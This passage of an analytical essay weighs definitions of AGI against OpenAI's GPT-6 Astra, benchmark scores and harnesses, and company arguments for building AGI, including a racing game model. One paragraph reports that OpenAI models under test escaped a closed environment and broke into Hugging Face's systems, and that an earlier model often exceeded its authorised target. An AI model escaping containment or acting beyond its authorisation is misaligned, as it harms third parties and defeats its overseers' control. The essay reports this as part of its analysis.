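It still includes breadth. "Any task humans can do" is as wide a range as any definition of AGI covers, and the requirement to exceed humans at all of it is stricter than most. The preference for specialists may also make no difference to an evaluator. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that some large models already send each query to specialised parts of themselves, and suggest combining separate specialists into larger systems. A company could sell such a combination as one product, and under Burnell and colleagues' protocol it would count as a single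 system with a broad profile.

The measure also needs a list of tasks on which to time the learning. The choice of tasks will affect the result, since a system may learn new video games quickly and new languages slowly. For tasks beyond human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues include only those that have "utility". They don't define the word, but they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. If economic value were the test, their proposal would share the Charter's problem that valuable work changes as machines take it over.

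## Has AGI already been reached?

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios, 2026). He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

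Brockman was less definite when reporters pressed him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which he conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The contract was OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Before the companies amended it in April, reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. Because of the amendment, an OpenAI executive could use the term in September without starting a dispute over those payments.

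OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" but never calls it AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) distinguishes Brockman's opinion from the company's official position. The AGI claim is therefore Brockman's personal view, and as a senior executive he has an obvious interest in it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just criticized the term "AGI". He discussed it in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, a podcast interview scheduled for 1 September, according to the show's *Trailer*. "At best it's a very poorly defined term," he said, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. "I was going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term." Some headlines quoted only "irrelevant marketing term", which makes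 him sound more certain than he was.

Altman's view of AGI has kept changing. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, noted that he had gone from treating AGI as imminent to calling the term unhelpful within a year. Windows Central later reported that he had suggested AGI might already have "whooshed by". On 30 August 2026, the Japanese site Ledge.ai reported that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. If so, he presumably didn't think Astra, then days from release, already qualified.

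### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test based on François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The nonprofit that runs the test tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The test measures whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

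ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries out its moves. Each game takes many separate requests to the model. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model receives the information it needs about the game and can carry forward any notes it writes, but the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

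Keeping that reasoning affected Astra's score far more than the level of reasoning effort did. Under the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including no reasoning effort. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness.

However, the title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the results in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's official score under the Standard harness was 7.8 per cent. Tripling that would give only about 23, so most of the distance to 99.9 must be due to the newer model. Comparing 99.9 with 7.8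 is misleading because the scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits it printed that comparison, and OpenAI's launch table also makes it easy to draw. On the same harness, Astra scores 62.7 to Sol's 7.8, an eightfold improvement.

The fairer score depends on the purpose. Human players could remember why they made their last move, and the adapter lets Astra do the same. Using the adapter is also closer to what a customer would do. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness too.

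Astra's efficiency in the games is awkward for sceptics. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But the count covers only actions taken inside a game and excludes what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition is supposed to take into account.

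ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world because they have a narrow format, fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The organisation had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect result would not prove AGI.

### Current systems against each definition

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems of September 2026, mostly to Astra because the claim of AGI was made about that system. "Untested" means nobody has published the comparison the definition requires.

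| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-ended range of mental tasks, at any level of skill | Met | Language models have had this range for years |
| "Emerging" AGI, the lowest of Google DeepMind's general levels | Met | Google DeepMind gave the models of 2023 this rating |
| "Competent" AGI, better than half of skilled people at a wide range of tasks | Untested | There are no results from skilled people on most of the tasks |
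| Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Untested | OpenAI's launch results include no broad comparison with workers |
| Nearly all non-physical work at expert level, on projects lasting months | Unmet | Astra fails many much shorter office tasks |
| Success across every computable environment | Untested | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no human threshold |
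| Learning any skill as efficiently as a human | Untested | The strong result covers one kind of game |
| A well-educated adult's whole range of mental abilities | Unmet | Lasting memory still depends on notes and searches |
| Human percentiles in ten faculties | Untested | The protocol needs a large human sample and tests that barely exist |

OpenAI would have to judge itself by the Charter's definition. Astra comes closer to the "highly autonomous" part of it than the company's earlier models, as Business Standard observes. Given a goal, it can research a topic online, update records, build a website or install and troubleshoot software, largely by itself. In OpenAI's tests it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer and gives partial credit. It took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took about 75 and scored lower. It scored 59.3 per cent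 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business processes that involve several applications, it scored 41.4 per cent. That is more than double Sol's 18.1, but an employer would expect a person to complete more than two in five assignments.

These percentages don't show whether Astra outperforms people, because OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to the Charter's definition, since it covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the Astra announcement and the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Even a high score would have been incomplete evidence, because GDPval tests single tasks and a job involves months of connected ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran a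 version of GDPval and found that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The firm also found declines in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

Astra scored barely higher than Sol on the same firm's overall index. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Live Science treats this as a contradiction of OpenAI's claims, although OpenAI published the figures itself. The scores make it hard to explain why Astra in particular should mark the arrival of AGI. If general capability is what counts, Fable 5.1 had an equal or better claim when Astra came out. Astra's claim is stronger if computer use and new mathematics count for more, but anyone arguing this has to justify that weighting.

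Reliability matters because nobody checks each step of an autonomous worker's work. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent for Astra, down from 12.2 for Sol, but this appears to count only false claims about what the model itself can do. On its own test, at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92 per cent for Sol to 51 for Astra. Both results show a large improvement, but they are too far apart to be measures of the same thing, and neither gives the share of ordinary answers that are wrong.

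A worker also has to stay within its instructions. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but it is only one test, which OpenAI designed around a known failure. Live Science reports that after Astra's launch, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

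Some of the published numbers also changed. Live Science reports that OpenAI briefly cut the hallucination rate on its page to 2.0 per cent before restoring 4.2, and that a draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 instead of 99.9. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the best score. The changes to the hallucination rate are hard to explain, but the ARC-AGI-3 change probably reflects how OpenAI chooses which score to report. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort, and ARC Prize's results list 98.6 at maximum effort and 99.9 at the setting called "high". Picking the best of six settings slightly inflates a model's score, but here it made almost no difference.

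Continual learning is the clearest gap between Astra and an educated adult. A new employee who learns on Monday why a repair failed will usually remember on Friday without looking it up. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can lose this sort of detail. To address this, it gave Astra a feature, experimental at launch, for keeping notes in the company's coding tool Codex and searching earlier parts of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a workaround, while Burnell and colleagues would give Astra credit if it worked. Neither group has published a result for Astra. Requiring a system to recall things over several weeks would be a good test of whether the difference matters in practice.

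Physical work is easier to judge. Astra can design a mechanical part, book a tennis court or order food, but people or other machines have to do any physical work involved. OpenAI's launch results include no test with a robot. Astra's inability to do physical work itself counts against it mainly under the Charter's definition. If a large share of valuable work is physical, Astra would have to outperform people at nearly everything else to outperform them at "most" valuable work.

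### The case that AGI is here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI was reached years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University reached the same conclusion because language models can do things that nobody directly trained them to do. They argued that a language model, like a chess program, learns a single task, but that predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and much knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

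People seem to be a counterexample, because language and general thinking are separate in the human brain. Someone who loses their language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. Users can ask them for an open-ended set of things, and where a model is weak, it can use another program. This convincingly explains why the models are so broad, but it would also mean that the first large models, which could hardly hold a conversation, were AGI. In that case, the arrival of AGI changed little, and OpenAI has since been trying to build something that already existed.

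Brockman's case rests on high ability as well as breadth. He argued that the same models can solve century-old mathematical problems and help people in their personal lives, and he stressed that Astra often operates a computer at superhuman speed. One of the launch results concerns gaps between prime numbers. For over a decade, the smallest proven bound was 246, meaning that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped bring it down to 186. Few people could contribute to such a proof, and probably none of them could also match Astra's range.

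Anyone would call a person with these abilities highly intelligent. In people, extraordinary skill at mathematics is good evidence of ordinary skills, such as remembering last week's conversation or finishing routine paperwork, but the AutomationBench score shows that this isn't true of current AI. The mathematical results establish that Astra can do far more than talk fluently, but they are much weaker evidence that it can do the thousands of ordinary tasks in between.

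Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). His statement adds little evidence, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and, as Business Standard notes, he had already said in March, six months before Astra, that he thought AGI had effectively arrived. Brockman had also committed himself before the launch. In the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, published before Astra came out, he told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI."

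### The case against

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and he is probably right. But most definitions of AGI don't require a system to match every human ability, and one odd failure would not show that a system can't match humans on the vast majority of tasks. A pattern of such failures would be stronger evidence against AGI, especially if they occurred in ordinary work. Walsh is more convincing when he says that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to adapt to new problems and leaves out many other parts of intelligence.

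Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted AGI before companies took it up, objects that current systems need too much data and computing power. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would be more compact than a human and have read less, yet learn and reason much better. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result does not resolve this objection, because learning a game in a few moves after reading most of what humanity has written is different from learning quickly with little prior knowledge. However, Bach asks for a system that learns much better than people do, which is more than AGI requires. An employer who needed a contract drafted would also have no reason to care how much the system had read.

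Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first remark may be less of a criticism than it sounds, because a system that could do everything an experienced researcher can do, and do it faster, would be AGI by almost any definition. But Goertzel is describing only what Astra did for him, which leaves open how much of his work it could take over. The prime-number result is at least some evidence of originality, although OpenAI says only that Astra "helped establish" it, not how much of the idea came from the model.

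Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the whole argument lacks a foundation because no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. She asks which humans a "generally smarter" system has to beat, at what, and with what tools. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI, but without a measure, nobody can show whether it has. Some definitions are also clear enough to use. If a definition requires a system to handle months of expert work, a system that fails at short office tasks does not meet it, even though the full requirement may be hard to test.

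### Which disagreements are about facts?

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Both know that language models can do a very wide range of tasks and that they learned from an enormous amount of text. Agüera y Arcas thinks that range is enough to call them AGI, while Bach also cares how much text they needed to acquire it. No benchmark result could settle this, because they disagree about what the term should mean. Benchmarks also can't settle whether AGI must be able to do physical work, or whether a searchable set of notes should count as memory.

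Brockman and Walsh disagree partly about facts. Walsh predicts that Astra will fail at things children find easy, and anyone with access to the model can look for such failures. Researchers could also test whether Astra can replace an experienced office worker by giving Astra and a group of such workers the same assignments over several months, without help, and having people judge the results without knowing which are Astra's. A poor result for Astra would refute the claim that it meets the Charter's definition for office work. Agüera y Arcas could accept that result and still consistently say that AGI arrived years ago.

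## What reasons do the companies give for building AGI?

Companies are still trying to make AI far more capable, whether or not AGI has arrived. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg expect more capable AI to speed up science and make people much better off. Hassabis also hopes to learn how minds work. Amodei adds that democracies need powerful AI before dictatorships get it, and that careful companies should be among those at the front because someone will build it anyway. These leaders write less about the money to be made from automating work, though investors presumably care about it a good deal.

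All four stand to gain wealth or influence if people accept these arguments, which is a reason to examine the premises closely but not to assume they are false. A good reason to build better AI isn't always a reason to build AGI. A hospital that wants to miss fewer tumours needs a program that reads scans well, but the program doesn't also need to be able to draft a contract.

### Faster science and medicine

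Amodei, who started out as a biologist, has made the most detailed case. His argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. A few major discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
2. With many more talented researchers, these discoveries would come at least ten times as fast.
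3. Powerful AI could do those researchers' work, including designing experiments and directing lab robots or people to carry them out.
4. Treatments that work very well get through trials and reach patients fairly quickly.

Amodei concludes that powerful AI, once it arrives, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the essay, the biology writer Niko McCarty summarises the advances Amodei imagines: preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and eliminating most cancers. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei thought AI could cure most major diseases in "the next 5–10 years". He also wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, many more people will die for every year they are delayed.

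The second premise is the most doubtful. Amodei supports it by observing that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also points out that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. But a scientist who makes one famous discovery also attracts money, equipment and gifted students, which help with the next. And although CRISPR gene editing was waiting for an idea, a discovery that had to wait for a slow experiment would suggest the opposite.

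Amodei accepts that experiments limit the pace. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and eighteen months of growing cells and running animal tests. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take eighteen months, only a quarter less time than before. But he argues that many discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could run far more projects at once. That would produce more discoveries per year even if each took almost as long as before, provided there were enough laboratories, animals and patients. He doesn't expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

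AlphaFold, the best evidence that AI can transform part of a science, is a specialised program. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain, and AlphaFold 2 solved the problem in 2020 (Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, 2026). The problem suited a specialised program unusually well because biologists had already posed the question, thousands of known structures were available for training, and anyone could check a prediction against a measured shape.

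Google has had similar success in other fields. In an earlier article, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) list work on controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, multiplying matrices faster, finding new materials and forecasting the weather. Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs to build on such breakthroughs in drug discovery. Most of the listed results came from systems designed for one kind of problem, and none of this work required AGI.

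Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". It shows that AI can beat human experts at an important scientific problem once people have defined it. It doesn't show that AI can choose a promising disease to study, notice that an experiment has gone wrong or decide when to give up on a drug. Amodei's third premise requires all of these abilities. So does Hassabis's hope, reported in Telecom Live's *ET@Davos 2026* (2026), that AGI will generate new theories. GPT-6 Astra's contribution to the proof about prime numbers is better evidence for this kind of ability, but mathematical research doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow, as biological research often does.

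The scientific argument supports building something broader than AlphaFold, though not necessarily AGI. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would have to read papers, write software, plan for months and manage people, but not compose music or prepare a tax return. The more of medicine's remaining problems resemble protein folding, the less medicine would lose by relying on specialised programs, but nobody has a good estimate of how many do.

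### Material abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman claims that intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress. He expects both to become plentiful in the 2030s, as robots build more robots and data centres and the price of intelligence falls close to that of the electricity used to produce it. He argues that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. In *Three Observations* (2025), he describes AGI as in one sense just another tool in a long history of human progress.

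The condition in brackets is a big one, because cheap production doesn't determine who gets the products, and some things, such as land in city centers, would stay scarce. Altman concedes part of this. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and in *Our principles* he says governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the gains.

Amodei suggests that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would double its size every four to seven years. He is less sure that poor countries would benefit, because a clever plan cannot simply remove corruption and weak institutions. He gives income per head as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Even if sub-Saharan incomes grew by 20 per cent a year, they would take about 20 years to reach today's American level.

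OpenAI's favourite comparison is with electricity. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describe how power lines brought light, pumps and refrigerators to American towns in the 1920s and eventually made many other advances possible. But electricity did this without being intelligent, so the comparison supports making a useful technology cheap and widely available, which companies could do with the AI they already have.

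A better argument for generality is that production can go only as fast as its slowest step, so if machines do nine steps out of ten, the people who do the tenth still limit the output. Altman's robots are meant to remove every such limit by mining the ore, driving the trucks and running the factories. But the mining robot needn't be able to drive a truck, so a large collection of specialised machines might be enough. General AI would help most with unexpected problems and with jobs too rare to justify a machine of their own.

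In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, his letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg writes that giving everyone a superintelligence of their own would matter even more than abundance, because society has always progressed through individuals pursuing their own aims. He accuses unnamed rivals of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". His essay of August 2026 calls invention "the primary purpose of superintelligence", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

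OpenAI denies that the accusation describes its own plans. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". A personal assistant needs a wide range of abilities because people's aims differ so much, but it rarely needs superhuman ones. A person who wants to open a bakery, for example, would do well with the advice of a competent accountant and an experienced baker. Invention is a stronger reason to go beyond human level, but when Zuckerberg appeals to it, his argument becomes much like Amodei's.

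### Understanding intelligence

Hassabis, who studied neuroscience before he founded DeepMind, has long had a scientific reason for wanting AGI, apart from its usefulness. He told Fortune that AI is a way to understand human minds as well as a tool for understanding the universe. In *The future of intelligence*, a Google DeepMind podcast interview, he says researchers would build AGI, treat it as a simulation of the mind and compare it with a real one. Any differences might show what is special about people, perhaps creativity, emotion, dreaming or consciousness.

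The comparison assumes that AGI and the brain would be similar enough for their differences to be informative. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying an aeroplane reveals little about how a bird controls its feathers. If AGI could do everything a person does except dream, dreaming might be unnecessary for intelligence, or engineers might just have found another way to do whatever dreaming does for the brain. Researchers would need to know how both systems work, not just what they can do.

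Curiosity is the clearest argument for building general AI in particular, since a chess program can't serve as a model of a whole mind. But researchers can also learn a lot from less capable systems. Amodei mentions a mechanism that researchers first found in an artificial network and later found in the brains of mice. Curiosity also doesn't justify much hurry, since the findings would be just as interesting ten years later, and a laboratory could study AGI without selling it to millions of people.

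### Commercial return

None of these essays gives profit as the main reason for building AGI. Altman writes that OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity is why it buys huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and businesses that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year. He calls this a trap because so much money creates strong resistance to even simple restraints. Quartz interpreted the same essay as partly a positioning statement by a company that stands to benefit.

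A simple reconstruction of the commercial argument is that employers spend vast amounts on mental work, and if AI can do it for less, they will pay a developer some of what they save. Training a model costs far more than copying it, so the developer would like to sell one model to every kind of employer. Jobs also consist of many different tasks, and a program needs to do nearly all of them to replace a worker. If it only enters figures, a firm still needs a bookkeeper to phone a supplier about a missing invoice or work out why a payment looks wrong.

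The hope of replacing whole jobs is a commercial reason for building general AI, although specialised programs can also make money. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He also worries that people whose work the economy no longer needs could lose political influence.

The argument is weaker than the size of the wage bill suggests. If several companies sell AI of similar quality, competition will push the price towards the cost of running it. Altman predicts this when he says intelligence will cost little more than electricity. Low prices would help create abundance, but they would make it harder for a company to recover what it spent on training. A developer can expect large profits only if it stays ahead of its rivals or sells so much that small margins are enough. Even large profits would only be a reason for investors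 to pay for AGI, and other people would need a different reason to want it.

### National advantage

In his argument about national power, Amodei asks readers to imagine that only one country has powerful AI, equivalent to 50 million people who are each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks rivals with nothing similar would be consistently outmatched, and he isn't confident that even nuclear weapons would protect them. The leading country might also pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help design the next. A dictatorship in that position could dominate other countries and make itself almost impossible to overthrow. OpenAI made this point more briefly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), warning that an autocratic government with a decisive lead could do the world grievous harm.

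Amodei therefore wants democracies to have the lead when powerful AI arrives. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. By January 2026 he had added that a lead of a few years would let democracies develop AI more carefully and still stay ahead.

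The conclusion depends on democracies using their lead well. Amodei sees the danger. On his list of those who might misuse AI to seize power, he puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second and AI companies fourth. A lead also doesn't necessarily make a government careful. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese official who distrusted the United States could also make Amodei's argument with the countries reversed.

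Many of the military uses Amodei fears don't require AGI. One specialised system could steer a swarm of drones and another could search intercepted messages for signs of dissent. Advising a government on diplomacy, war and economic policy together would take much broader ability. A self-reinforcing lead would need AI that was excellent at AI research, but not necessarily at anything else. So a government worried about falling behind would have reason to care about several specialised abilities long before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

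### The careful developer

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Amodei draws a further conclusion from the claim that nobody can stop it. His argument has four premises:

1. If one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make the others more careful.
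4. These improvements outweigh any danger the company adds by speeding up the competition.

This argument gives no independent reason to want AGI. Someone who wished that nobody would ever build it could accept all four premises and still join Anthropic. The argument supports building general AI only because rivals are building it, and a company that made only protein models would have little influence over them.

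The first premise also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. "Nearly as fast" might mean a delay of one month or of two years, and two years could matter a great deal for safety research. But the fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and a simple game shows why.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies can each race to AGI or wait, where waiting means taking longer over safety, not giving up. Each company values winning at 1, a win by its rival at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if both wait, 15 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both race. If there is no disaster, a company that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time, and if both race or both wait, each has an even chance of winning. The numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

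If both wait, each company's expected value is the chance of avoiding disaster times the average value of winning and losing:

$$0.95\times(0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.4)=0.665$$

A company that races alone gets more, even though a disaster is more likely:

$$0.85\times(0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.4)=0.799$$

The table gives one company's expected value in all four cases. The last column repeats the calculation for a company that values its rival's win at 0.9.

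| This company | Its rival | Chance of disaster | Value if a rival's win is worth 0.4 | Value if a rival's win is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 5% | 0.665 | 0.903 |
| Races | Waits | 15% | 0.799 | 0.842 |
| Waits | Races | 15% | 0.391 | 0.774 |
| Races | Races | 25% | 0.525 | 0.713 |

If each company values a rival's win at 0.4, racing is its best choice whatever the rival does. Racing gives it 0.799 instead of 0.665 if the rival waits, and 0.525 instead of 0.391 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 0.525 each, though each would get 0.665 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company has made a mistake but both would be better off with an agreement they could enforce.

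At 0.9, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, waiting gives 0.903 and racing gives 0.842. If the rival races, waiting gives 0.774 and racing gives 0.713. The best choice switches from racing to waiting at about 0.74. The two columns differ only in how much each company minds losing, since the technology and its dangers are the same in both.

How much a company values a rival's success matters for OpenAI in particular, because its Charter counts helping others to build beneficial AGI as success. A company that fully believed this would value a rival's safe success almost as much as its own. It might still race if it thought the rival's AGI would be badly built or serve a dictatorship. An investor who owned shares in only one of the companies would probably value a rival's win much less.

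In the game, the chance of disaster rises from 15 to 25 per cent when a second company joins one that is already racing. The careful-developer argument therefore depends on the second company influencing the first enough to bring the combined risk below 15 per cent. Amodei believes that Anthropic has this kind of effect, but the game doesn't test whether he is right. It also leaves out other factors, such as the lives that earlier cures might save and the presence of more than two companies.

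### Does the race argument help to create the race?

A company that builds AGI because others will build it anyway gives other companies the same reason to build it. Rivals try to beat its models, and its success helps persuade investors to fund those rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft document for a possible share offering around the time Amodei called for a slower pace.

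The argument can also change what the companies want. If executives keep hearing that their rivals are reckless or hostile, they may come to value a rival's win at 0.4 instead of 0.9, and in the game this change alone is enough to start a race.

Expectations can have the same effect. Suppose a company values a rival's win at 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises to 25 per cent if even one company races. The company then does better by waiting if its rival waits (0.76 against 0.72) and by racing if its rival races (0.60 against 0.48). Both companies therefore wait if each trusts the other to wait, but both race, and end up worse off, if each is convinced that the other will race. In these conditions, telling everyone that a race is inevitable can cause the companies to race.

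Amodei gave his fullest reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this. But he denies that the danger is fixed in advance. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety methods because good practices attract employees, customers and favourable press. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

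The story about job candidates is plausible, but it comes from the head of the company it favours. It also shows only that companies copy what helps them recruit, which may not be what prevents a disaster. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so it is very hard to test the larger claim that the company has made the world safer, or a sceptic's claim that it has made things worse.

Amodei's view of how far AI can be slowed has changed. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a path to a slight moderation. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. These positions are compatible if he has only become more worried, but in January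 he made slowing down sound less achievable than he now thinks it is.

The companies also reply that no single developer can end the race by leaving it. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They called for an international organisation to help the world slow development when necessary. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman then agreed with Amodei's call in September. In the original game, an agreement to wait gives each company an extra 0.14, but either could gain another 0.134 by secretly breaking it. This is why Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators, who have similar access to employees and can check whether a company is keeping its promises.

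China makes the plan much harder to carry out. Amodei wants the United States to seek an understanding with Beijing on safety, but he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. If Beijing sees the plan that way, it has little reason to slow down, and American companies can keep saying that someone else will build AGI if they don't.

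## Do the companies act as if they mean it?

It takes different evidence to show that leaders believe AGI is achievable, that this belief directs what their companies do, and that their promises of public benefit are binding. An executive can sincerely believe that AGI is coming and still run a company as if its only goal were to sell office software. An executive can also organise a whole company around AGI without being obliged to share the benefits.

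The evidence that people in the industry sincerely believe in AGI is strongest for those who did so before there was much money in it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites Shane Legg's estimate from 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. It is harder to tell what other executives believe. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in February 2025 that a company's claim to have reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Eight months later, Microsoft signed a contract in which large sums depended on OpenAI declaring that it had reached AGI.

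### The AGI clause

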